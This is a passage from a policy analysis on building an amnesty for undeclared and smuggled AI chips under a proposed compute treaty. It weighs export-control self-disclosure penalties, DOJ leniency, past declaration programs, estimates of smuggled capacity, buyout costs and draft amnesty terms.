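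If the company meets the deadline, everything in the full account counts as disclosed on the date of the first notice. The date matters because a company gets no credit if an agency has already learned much the same information from someone else and opened an inquiry. A short email can therefore protect the company while it investigates. A chip register could do the same by letting an owner who finds an unrecorded server report its location immediately and supply the purchase history later.

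The company's senior managers must authorize the disclosure. If an engineer writes to the bureau on her own, the company gets no credit for it.

Companies need to file only a short report for minor mistakes, such as records lost in a flood, and can combine several into one quarterly filing. The Bureau of Industry and Security promises in its guidance, *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, to respond with a warning or no-action letter within 60 days. The bureau introduced this faster process in June 2022. By the following April, it had seen no material change in the number of disclosures, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy*. Ten months is a short time to judge the effect of simpler paperwork.

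### How disclosure changes the fine

The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote its penalty guidelines in September 2024, in *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024). The starting fine depends on whether the company disclosed the violation and whether the bureau considers it "egregious". The bureau bases that judgment mainly on how deliberate the violation was, what managers knew and how much it harmed national security. The table shows the highest starting fine for an illegal sale worth $1 million.

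| Type of case | Company disclosed | Company did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Egregious | $1 million | $2 million |

The $2 million figure is the legal maximum, which is twice the value of the sale or a fixed sum ($364,992 in 2024), whichever is greater. For a single $30,000 chip the fixed sum applies, so the maximum is about 12 times the chip's price. The Bureau of Industry and Security then adjusts the starting figure for other circumstances. Its *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766* still had the 2024 text in August 2026.

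The 2024 revision of the guidelines made it much more expensive to admit a large violation. For a company that disclosed an ordinary violation involving a $100 million sale, the starting penalty rose from at most $125,000 to as much as $50 million. The bureau thought the old caps were too low to deter anyone.

Disclosure still halves the starting penalty, but that gives a company little reason to disclose if it is unlikely to be caught. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a company that cares only about its expected fine would not disclose unless its chance of being caught was at least 50 percent.

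In 2023 the bureau also announced that it would count a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation against the company, and it added this rule to its regulations in the 2024 revision. Previously, a company that found a violation and kept quiet gave up the discount but faced no extra penalty. Suppose that keeping quiet now raised the fine in the ordinary case above from $1 million to $2 million. Disclosing and paying $500,000 would then make sense once the chance of detection reached 25 percent. The rule applies only to violations that a company has discovered, which could discourage some companies from looking, though the bureau can also penalize them for weak compliance programs.

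These terms are less secure than the immunity Congress gave gun owners in 1968. Under the regulations, disclosure creates no enforceable rights, and the bureau can still refer the company to the Justice Department.

### When the Justice Department declines to prosecute

Willful violations of export law are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Since 2016, the Justice Department's National Security Division has had a policy on companies that confess. The 2024 version normally offered them a non-prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors do not bring charges as long as the company meets certain conditions.

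On March 10, 2026, the department replaced this with a single policy for nearly all corporate crime. Prosecutors will now drop a case if the company discloses voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly, and there are no "aggravating circumstances" (Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van, 2026, *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*). On March 30 the division confirmed that the policy covers export controls, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions*.

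Aggravating circumstances include a serious offense, misconduct throughout the company, severe harm and a record of earlier violations. The policy does not specify how prosecutors will judge seriousness. Fagell and colleagues point out that the division has long regarded export offenses as unusually serious, so it could use this exception against many companies that come forward.

McDermott's *DOJ incentivizes corporate self-disclosures in first uniform policy* notes that a company can also fail to qualify if the department already knew of the misconduct, or if the company already had a duty to disclose it or waited unreasonably long to do so. A company that narrowly fails to qualify generally gets a non-prosecution agreement of up to three years and a fine reduced by 50 to 75 percent, according to Clifford Chance's *DOJ Issues First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary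 Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026). The department publishes its decisions not to prosecute under the policy, so a company's admission becomes public even if it avoids prosecution.

Companies had few precedents to go by. Fagell and colleagues counted four public resolutions in a decade under the division's own policies. In two of them, employees had deceived the organization, so it was more a victim than an offender.

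In June 2026, the German manufacturer Bosch became the first company to avoid prosecution for an export offense under the new policy. Two of its subsidiaries had sold Huawei more than $70 million of sensors and software without US licenses between 2020 and 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* says that Bosch's compliance staff were ill-equipped to advise on the rule and that the company missed several warnings from other firms. Bosch reported the sales while still investigating them.

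Bosch paid a $36.2 million civil fine and agreed to give up $11.4 million in profits, with $7.8 million of the fine counting toward that amount. It therefore owed about $39.8 million in total, or three and a half times the profit. Commerce had already halved its penalty calculation to reward Bosch's disclosure and cooperation, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Bosch also added 66 people to its compliance staff, which a start-up with a few servers could not do.

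The case shows that an ordinary business can confess to large illegal sales without facing prosecution. But Bosch maintained that it had made mistakes and had not broken the law willfully, and the department agreed not to investigate further. A company that knowingly bought smuggled chips could not count on the same treatment.

The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Bosch's lawyers in a letter that prosecutors may still charge any individual, including Bosch employees. A company seeking leniency must hand over the relevant facts, which may include evidence against its own staff. The manager who ordered an illegal purchase may also help decide whether to disclose it.

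### Penalties in the chip industry

In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Cadence had not voluntarily disclosed the sales. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. They had falsified shipping papers to hide the scheme.

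The table adds other recent export cases. The Exyte figure comes from Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026), and the figures for Applied Materials, Seagate, Teledyne FLIR and GlobalFoundries come from Long's *Should We Voluntarily Self-Disclose?* (2026).

| Company | Voluntarily disclosed? | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Seagate | No | $300 million |
| Applied Materials | No | $252.5 million |
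| Cadence | No | over $140 million |
| Bosch | Yes | $39.8 million |
| Exyte | Yes | $1.5 million |
| Teledyne FLIR | Yes | $1 million |
| GlobalFoundries | Yes | $500,000 |

These totals exaggerate the benefit of disclosing, because the violations differed greatly in size and seriousness. Seagate's penalty was about 27 percent of the value of the hard drives it had sold Huawei, which was about $1.1 billion. GlobalFoundries paid about 3 percent of the value of the $17.1 million of chip wafers it had shipped after a data-entry error. Bosch disclosed its violations but paid more than half the value of its sales, a larger share than Seagate. The cases also leave out every company that stayed silent and escaped detection.

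Exyte, which builds semiconductor factories, could have had to pay more than $5 million, so its disclosure probably saved it money. But the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warns that if the government penalizes disclosures more aggressively, companies may prefer to deal with violations internally.

### Why diverted chips could stay hidden

An amnesty that forgave only late registration would leave the buyer of a smuggled chip exposed to export penalties. Under section 764.2(e), nobody may buy, store, use or sell an item while knowing that someone exported it illegally. A company that declared such a chip and described its history would give the government evidence that it had broken this rule. Even an innocent buyer who later learned that the chip was smuggled would need permission to keep using it.

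Suppose a company paid $600,000 for 20 smuggled H100s and can keep using them at a monitored site if it registers them. The amnesty waives the $50,000 per chip penalty for late registration but does not cover the export offense. If the bureau considered the purchase egregious but accepted the declaration as a voluntary disclosure, the starting figure for the export penalty could be as high as $600,000, or $30,000 per chip, in which case registering would gain the company nothing.

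If the company stayed silent with a one-in-ten chance of detection, it would risk a $50,000 penalty and a $60,000 export fine per chip, or $110,000 in total. Hiding each chip would still be worth 0.9 × $30,000 − 0.1 × $110,000, or $16,000. Registering would be the better choice only if the chance of detection exceeded about 21 percent, ignoring the risk that the company's managers would go to prison. If the amnesty also covered the export offense, registering would be worth the full $30,000, so the company would come forward. A lot of computing capacity could depend on this choice, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled.

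A late chip declaration might not qualify for the Justice Department's existing leniency. Kelley Drye's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) says that a company must report to the Justice Department itself, not only to a regulator. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) interprets the policy as allowing credit for some disclosures to other agencies. A company declaring its chips to a new agency could not be sure which interpretation would apply.

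If a compulsory register required owners to say how they had obtained their chips, prosecutors might argue that a company that confessed to smuggling already had a duty to disclose it, so the confession was not voluntary. The law creating the register would have to rule out that argument.

Export rules already offer some help to buyers who did nothing wrong. Since 2024, anyone who learns of an illegal export can report it and ask for permission to keep or use the item, even if someone else committed the violation. They need only notify the bureau to return it to the United States. But permission covers only future use, so a buyer who knew about the smuggling remains liable for the purchase.

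### The chemical industry's late declarations

American chemical companies already file declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the first ones were about three years late because the government was not ready. The treaty, which took effect on April 29, 1997, requires each member country to declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals above set quantities, so that inspectors can check that nobody is using them to make weapons. The first declarations were due within 30 days.

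The US government had ratified the treaty but had no law requiring private companies to provide the information. The Senate passed a bill in May 1997. The House then combined it with sanctions on foreign suppliers to Iran's missile program, and President Clinton vetoed the package in June 1998. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998. The Commerce Department published its regulations on December 30, 1999, and gave companies until the end of March 2000 to file.

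The Act set civil penalties of up to $5,000 for failing to file or keep required records and up to $25,000 for obstructing an inspection. Knowing violations could also bring up to a year in prison. The Act exempted the companies' information from public records requests to protect trade secrets. A $5,000 fine would give someone little reason to declare a $30,000 chip, since with a one-in-ten chance of detection the expected fine is only $500.

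There is little record of how many companies missed the March 2000 deadline, how many had to amend their declarations, or how often Commerce warned or fined them. The regulations allowed amendments, so officials could let companies correct errors without treating them as offenses. But the first round of declarations cannot show whether lenient treatment made them more complete. Chemical companies were also unusually willing to participate, because their main trade association had supported the treaty.

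The United States took 35 months to reach its own deadline for chemical companies, and that delay is a clearer warning for a chip agreement because MIRI's draft gives governments 120 days to register chips. An American chip owner could not legally be late until Congress had created the duty to declare. Unless Congress and the chip agency had the law and forms ready beforehand, the agreement's deadline could pass before owners had to declare anything, leaving them months to move their chips.

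### Companies and individual owners

A company usually finds it harder than an individual to keep a server hidden. Auditors ask managers to confirm in writing that they have disclosed known violations of law, and insurers may refuse to cover a problem that the company concealed when it bought the policy. Someone buying the company will want to inspect its records and has a reason to report any violations, since Commerce typically does not hold an acquired firm's earlier violations against a new owner who uncovers, corrects and discloses them.

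Employees add to the risk. If each person who knows about a server has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, a company where 20 people know has a 33 percent chance of being reported. If a reward doubled each person's chance to 4 percent, the company's risk would rise to 56 percent, enough to make disclosure worthwhile even if it only halved the fine. For an individual owner with only one person who could report the server, the risk would rise from 2 to 4 percent.

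Existing rewards for tipsters may not cover many illegal chip sales, because those sales break export rules without breaking sanctions. In sanctions cases with penalties above $1 million, a Treasury program pays tipsters 10 to 30 percent of the penalty, so a tip leading to a $5 million penalty could earn $500,000 to $1.5 million. A Commerce official said in 2023 that tipsters might receive money if an export violation also broke sanctions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporters Under Increasing Pressure to Disclose Violations*. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed similar payments for export cases in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act.

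Companies that report someone else's violation can earn credit against their own future penalties, even for unrelated conduct. For example, a server distributor might earn this credit by reporting a competitor that sells smuggled chips.

Rewards for tips can also discourage a company from disclosing if an employee's tip ends its chance of leniency. Under the 2026 Justice Department policy, a company can still qualify for leniency if it reports within 120 days of an internal complaint, according to Particle.news' *DOJ Unifies Corporate Self-Disclosure Policy Across the Department*. The company therefore still has a reason to confess when an employee has told both it and the government. Without such a rule, a company could lose its chance at a chip amnesty as soon as one employee reported it, even if its managers had only just learned of the undeclared chips.

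Companies also cannot invoke the privilege against self-incrimination. But these pressures are much weaker in a small private firm. If the owner bought the smuggled chips himself, has no outside auditor and employs two loyal friends, he faces nearly the same choice as an individual with a server at home. He could still go to prison even if the firm avoided prosecution by disclosing.

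## A worked amnesty for AI chips

A chip amnesty would have to work for owners as different as Amazon, which would declare its chips anyway, and a small firm whose owner knowingly bought smuggled servers. The completeness of the count is an average over such groups, weighted by capacity:

C = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ

Here s is a group's share of the world's computing capacity, and d is the fraction of the group's capacity that its owners declare. The first table illustrates the sum with invented figures.

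| Group | Share of capacity | Declared | Undeclared H100-equivalents, out of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large operators | 90% | 100% | 0 |
| Mid-sized firms | 7% | 90% | 140,000 |
| Small owners | 2% | 60% | 160,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 1% | 20% | 160,000 |
| Total | 100% | 97.7% | 460,000 |

A register that is 97.7 percent complete would still miss 460,000 H100-equivalents. The amnesty also has little effect on the percentage, because large operators hold almost all the chips. If every small owner and every holder of smuggled chips declared nothing, the register would still be 96.3 percent complete.

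### The current stock and who owns it

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) estimates that about 16 million of them were operating. The other 4 million were mostly in transit or awaiting installation. An owner could divert these more easily than chips in a running data center, so a declaration should include chips that haven't been installed.

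The stock has grown quickly since. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI found that quarterly sales had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued, companies would ship about 33 million more in 2026 and the total would pass 50 million by the end of the year. This extrapolation is rough. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, even the estimates of past sales could typically be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and they do not subtract retired chips.

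The latest figures on ownership and smuggling are for the end of 2025, so the calculations below use that date's total of 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI found that the five largest cloud companies owned 71 percent of the total, up from 63 percent in early 2024. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, used about 615,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 percent, and owned most of them.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million chips, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that they own very little of their hardware. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other cloud companies would have to declare it. Some sites also have several owners, such as a technology company and outside investors. If the law did not specify which owner must file, each could leave the filing to the others.

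About 10 percent of the computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is about 3 percent of the stock. Tavenner cites another estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but it counts chips rather than capacity. No source measures what small owners hold. The second table assumes they hold 3 percent, the lower of the two results from the earlier example of cluster sizes, and puts the remaining capacity in one broad middle group. The declaration rates are still assumptions.

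| Group | Share of capacity | Declared | Undeclared H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest cloud companies and SpaceX | 74% | 100% | 0 |
| Chinese companies and mid-sized firms elsewhere | 20% | 90% | 400,000 |
| Small owners | 3% | 60% | 240,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 3% | 20% | 480,000 |
| Total | 100% | 94.4% | 1,120,000 |

The undeclared capacity is more than twice that in the first table, although each group with a counterpart there has the same declaration rate. With a stock of 50 million and the same shares, the undeclared capacity would be 2.8 million.

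Sales records could identify the first buyer of much of this hardware. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for themselves, and those chips made up about 27 percent of the capacity shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia's chips made up another 65.5 percent, and four or five customers supply about half of its data center revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026). If those customers' share of the chips matched their share of the revenue, records from the three manufacturers would link about 59 percent of that quarter's capacity to a handful of buyers. Much of the rest passes through server makers and resellers. Some buyers also resell their chips. In July 2026 Compute Exchange opened a market for used H100s and A100s, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

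### Prices and how slowly chips lose value

*The market behind AI hardware*, the home page of Stoa's marketplace for AI chips, lists a price for each model. Stoa wants to attract traders and labels some figures on its site as illustrative, so its prices are only a guide. The last column shows each price divided by the chip's approximate capacity.

| Chip | Listed price | H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent |
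|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $9,490 | 0.33 | about $28,500 |
| H100 | $25,860 | 1 | $25,860 |
| H200 | $33,850 | 1 | $33,850 |
| B200 | $43,860 | 2.5 | about $17,500 |

Company accounts are a poor guide to what a used chip is worth. They usually spread its cost evenly over several years, and CoreWeave's lenders agreed to a six-year schedule, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *The Second Contract* (2026). After one year on that schedule, a B200 would be valued at 83 percent of its launch price. Used B200s were selling for 158 percent of the launch price in September 2026, according to figures from the data firm Silicon Data in 金融界's *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%，直线折旧在AI加速器市场明显失效* (2026). An agency that offered the accounting value would pay about half the market price.

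Chips also last a long time. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that cloud companies have retired older models after seven to nine years, while the chips still worked. At one American supercomputing center, staff replaced 0.36 percent of A100s and 0.82 percent of H100s a year. These rates come from only six replacements in total, but if the higher one held, 96 of every 100 hidden H100s would still work after five years. They could still be worth running. CoreWeave has signed contracts to rent out A100s, a model from 2020, into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

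### Why the largest hidden cluster matters

The percentage is the same whether a thousand hidden servers are in one building or spread among unconnected owners. Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed failed to find roughly 50,000 chips, which shows how large one holding can be. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, adds that Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

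Suppose one owner hid a cluster of 50,000 H100-equivalents and everyone else declared. The register would be 99.75 percent complete. At the training speeds that the MIRI team assumed for its timetable, the hidden cluster could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six hours. If 5,000 owners hid ten H100s each instead, the register would be just as complete, but each owner would need more than three years to reach the limit.

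A chip agency should therefore publish two figures, the estimated completeness and the size of the largest cluster that could still be missing. It could estimate the second by subtracting the chips each buyer declared or resold from those delivered to it, then ranking the differences. For example, a Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would contain about 74,000 chips at Megaspeed's average price. Grunewald calculates that these chips would need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, in a country that has only a few hundred. Electricity records would help find a cluster that large, though they are little use for finding 16 chips.

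A buyer's line of business may reveal less. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings that trace banned Nvidia servers rented by the AI developer Moonshot to a drone distributor. The distributor had bought them from a subsidiary of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings.

### Changing one term at a time

No past program provides response rates that apply to a chip amnesty. The gun and tax programs covered different items and owners, and most changed several terms at once. Every rate in the next table is therefore a guess, and the results are useful only for comparing how much each term could matter. The baseline is a 120-day window with use immunity and no payment, in which owners may keep their chips at monitored sites. Each of the other rows changes one of these terms. All rows assume that the largest operators declare all their chips.

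| Terms | Middle group declares | Small owners declare | Smuggled chips declared | Completeness | Undeclared H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 60% | 20% | 94.4% | 1.12 million |
| 30 days | 80% | 40% | 15% | 91.7% | 1.67 million |
| 365 days | 95% | 75% | 15% | 95.7% | 0.86 million |
| No immunity | 85% | 45% | 2% | 92.4% | 1.52 million |
| Immunity that also covers export offenses | 90% | 65% | 45% | 95.3% | 0.94 million |
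| Market value | 92% | 75% | 35% | 95.7% | 0.86 million |
| Market value plus 20% | 93% | 80% | 45% | 96.4% | 0.73 million |

The one-year row is based on the assumptions that extra time helps people who had not heard of the law but also lets some holders of smuggled chips move them. The second assumption could be wrong. If the longer window raised the declaration rate for smuggled chips to 25 percent instead of lowering it to 15 percent, another 60,000 H100-equivalents would enter the register.

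Readers who prefer other declaration rates can adjust the result in proportion to each group's share of capacity. Raising the middle group's rate by ten percentage points adds 400,000 H100-equivalents, while the same increase for small owners or for smuggled chips adds only 60,000. But the middle group consists largely of companies that the agency can identify from sales records and contact without an amnesty, and the smuggled chips may include the largest hidden clusters.

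The value of a payment would also depend on the legal protection that comes with it. An owner of smuggled chips has to identify himself to collect the payment, so it is worth little to him if he could then be prosecuted for an export violation. The two payment rows include only use immunity, so they may be too optimistic about smuggled chips.

Uncertainty about the size of the smuggled stock matters as much as any of these choices. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If owners declared 20 percent, between 232,000 and 1.28 million would stay hidden. That range is wider than the difference between the best and worst rows of the table.

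### What a buyout would cost

In this example, small owners hold 600,000 H100-equivalents. Buying all of them would cost about $15.5 billion at the H100's listed price, about $10.5 billion if they were all B200s, and about $17 billion if they were all A100s.

Buying the world's entire end-2025 stock would cost roughly $350 billion at the B200's price per unit of capacity and $520 billion at the H100's. For a stock of 50 million, the range is about $0.9 trillion to $1.3 trillion. These sums leave out servers, networks and buildings, and no government could buy every chip at prices set by small trades. Most of the money would not increase the number of chips declared, because the largest operators would declare without it. A government might still buy everything for a different purpose, to take the chips out of use.

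Even a buyout limited to small owners pays many people who would have declared for free. In the table, offering market value raises small owners' declaration rate from 60 to 75 percent, which adds 90,000 H100-equivalents. If all the small owners who declared chose to sell, the government would pay $11.6 billion for 450,000 H100-equivalents. That is about $129,000 for each additional one declared, five times its price. Adding a 20 percent premium would cost another $3.3 billion and bring in 30,000 more. Letting owners keep their chips at a monitored site and helping them pay for the move would probably be a better use of the money.

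Some owners could not accept an offer. Cape Fear Advisors found that credit agreements at three cloud companies, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, bar them from selling their financed servers in the ordinary course of business. A smaller firm with a similar loan would need its lender's consent, or a law that overrode the contract and required that the lender be paid first. The firm could still declare its chips, so the agency should not make selling a condition of immunity.

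The government also has to decide which market price to pay. An agreement that restricted what owners could do with their chips would lower the legal price, perhaps sharply, while the illegal price could rise quickly, as it recently did in China. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that black-market prices for five-year-old A100 servers tripled to as much as $82,000 after a crackdown on smuggling and a freeze at customs. If such a server holds eight chips, that is about $10,250 each, only 8 percent more than Stoa's price. A market-value offer might therefore compete for old chips at first, but stricter enforcement during the amnesty could soon push the illegal price too high for the offer to compete.

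### How a premium could attract new chips

Raising the payment above the market price would encourage people to buy chips just to sell them to the government. With a 20 percent premium, someone could buy an H100 for $25,860 and surrender it for $31,032. A thousand chips would bring a profit of $5.2 million before transport and other costs. These purchases would also push up the market price, so to keep its premium at 20 percent, the government would have to keep raising its offer.

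Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. At Stoa's price they would be worth about $20 billion, so a neighboring jurisdiction that paid 20 percent more would offer their owners another $4 billion for moving them there. Monitoring those chips would have some value, but the country would have paid for chips whose location was already public and would be no closer to finding its own hidden ones.

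A premium could also make the register look more complete than it was. Suppose a country has 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents and the program collects 60,000, but dealers imported half of those to sell to it. Officials who counted all 60,000 as formerly hidden would think they had found 60 percent of the hidden stock, when they had found 30 percent. If factories were still producing, the payments would also help finance new chips.

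A government that paid a flat rate per H100-equivalent could accidentally pay a premium for some chips and too little for others. At $25,860 per H100-equivalent, the owner of a B200 would receive about $64,650 for a chip that costs $43,860, while the owner of an A100 would receive about $8,600, less than the chip is worth. Dealers would buy B200s to hand in, and small laboratories would keep their A100s. Setting a separate price for each model, as the Australian and New Zealand gun buybacks did, would avoid this.

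### Testing the safeguards

Paying only for chips that owners held before a cut-off date, set at the program's announcement, would remove most of the profit from buying chips to resell to the government. A serial number can help establish when a chip was made, but not who held it on a particular day. The Hong Kong H200s would pass a test based on manufacturing date alone. Owners would therefore need other evidence, such as an invoice, a shipping record or server usage logs. Many holders of smuggled chips could not supply it, so the cut-off should limit only payment. Owners who bought too late, or who cannot prove when they bought, should still be able to declare their chips.

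**Payments that fall over time.** The payment should fall at a rate that depends on what a chip earns while its owner waits to declare it. 金融界's article puts the rent for a B200 at about $5.61 an hour. The figure is rough, because the article is machine-written and its account of how fast rents had risen is inconsistent. At that rate, a fully rented B200 brings in about $4,000 a month before electricity and other costs. That is 9 percent of its listed price, so a year's rent would exceed the price.

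A payment that fell by ten percentage points a month would roughly cancel the incentive to wait. An owner who sold on the first day would receive $43,860, while one who waited four months would receive about $42,500 ($26,316 plus about $16,200 in rent). But people who had only just heard of the program would also be paid less. The program could avoid this by fixing the price on the day of declaration and letting the owner run the chips under monitoring until collection, since declaring early would then cost the owner nothing.

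**A ban on splitting clusters.** Splitting a cluster to stay under the draft treaty's threshold would distort measured completeness, because the chips would no longer count as covered. If owners of a quarter of small-owner capacity did this, 150,000 H100-equivalents would leave the register's scope without appearing as a shortfall. The law should add up all the chips a person or group of related companies controlled on the cut-off date, wherever they are now. This would not catch an owner who had already sold them to friends, so sellers should have to report any sale after that date.

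Keeping declarations confidential from export investigators, tax officials and competitors would make declaring less risky for owners. If this persuaded them to declare another 10 percent of both small-owner and smuggled capacity, the register would gain 120,000 H100-equivalents. But investigators would lose a source of leads on smugglers, and other governments could not check the entries themselves. An international inspectorate could hold the detailed records, give member governments only totals, and send its own inspectors to a random sample of sites.

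**Loss of protection once an investigation begins.** Without this rule, an owner could wait to declare until inspectors arrived. But applied strictly, the rule would remove the incentive to declare just when the agency was close to finding a large cluster. If Megaspeed had been hiding chips, ending all protection when the audit began would have given it a strong reason to move them.

Partial protection would work better. In the earlier example of a $30,000 chip, an owner who faced a one-in-two chance of detection would surrender it without payment if declaring it carried less than $10,000 in legal exposure. If the exposure were larger, he would do better to keep hiding it. An amnesty could therefore deny an owner under investigation any payment and immunity for export offenses, but still waive the penalty for late registration if he disclosed the chips before inspectors found them. How well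 this worked would depend on the size of the remaining export penalty.

### Draft terms

The terms below combine the safeguards with the cheaper options from the sensitivity table. They assume that a law already requires owners to register covered clusters.

| Subject | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Who declares | The company or person operating the chips must file. If it does not, the owner must. |
| What counts | All AI chips under common control on the cut-off date, if together they exceed 16 H100-equivalents, including chips in storage. |
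| Window | 120 days. A short notice giving the number of chips and their location is enough to meet the deadline, and the owner has 60 more days to supply the rest. |
| Immunity | No penalty for late registration. Use immunity covers the company, its owners and the employees who supply information. |
| Export offenses | Immunity for buying, holding or using smuggled chips acquired before the cut-off date. It does not cover people who smuggled or sold them. |
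| Payment | Owners may keep their chips at a monitored site. Small owners may instead sell lawfully acquired chips at a price set for each model before the announcement. |
| Cut-off date | The day before the announcement. Owners may declare chips acquired later but receive no payment for them. |
| Confidentiality | Only the inspectorate sees individual records. It may release them to prosecute a false declaration. |
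| Investigations | An owner loses payment and export immunity once the agency has evidence of a violation by that owner. A record of a lawful purchase is not such evidence. |
| After the window | A permanent safe harbor charges late owners a fee that rises on dates announced in advance. |

The export immunity covers buyers because the register lacks their declarations. Excluding smugglers and sellers keeps the amnesty from protecting the people who profited most, but it would also discourage distributors from declaring unsold smuggled stock, which could amount to thousands of chips in one warehouse. A government that cared most about finding large clusters might give such sellers some protection in return for their customer lists.

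Every participating government would have to make the same promises. After the window, governments would charge later entrants a higher fee, as the IRS has done, but owners would know the increases in advance.

The earlier guesses were that market-value payments would lead small owners to declare 75 percent of their capacity and that export immunity would lead owners to declare 45 percent of smuggled chips. If these terms achieved those rates, the register would be 95.6 percent complete, with about 880,000 H100-equivalents missing. Nearly half of those would belong to Chinese companies and mid-sized firms elsewhere. Sending letters to the buyers in manufacturers' sales records would cost little more than finding their current addresses. If the letters raised that group's declaration rate from 90 to 97 percent, the register would gain another 280,000 H100-equivalents.
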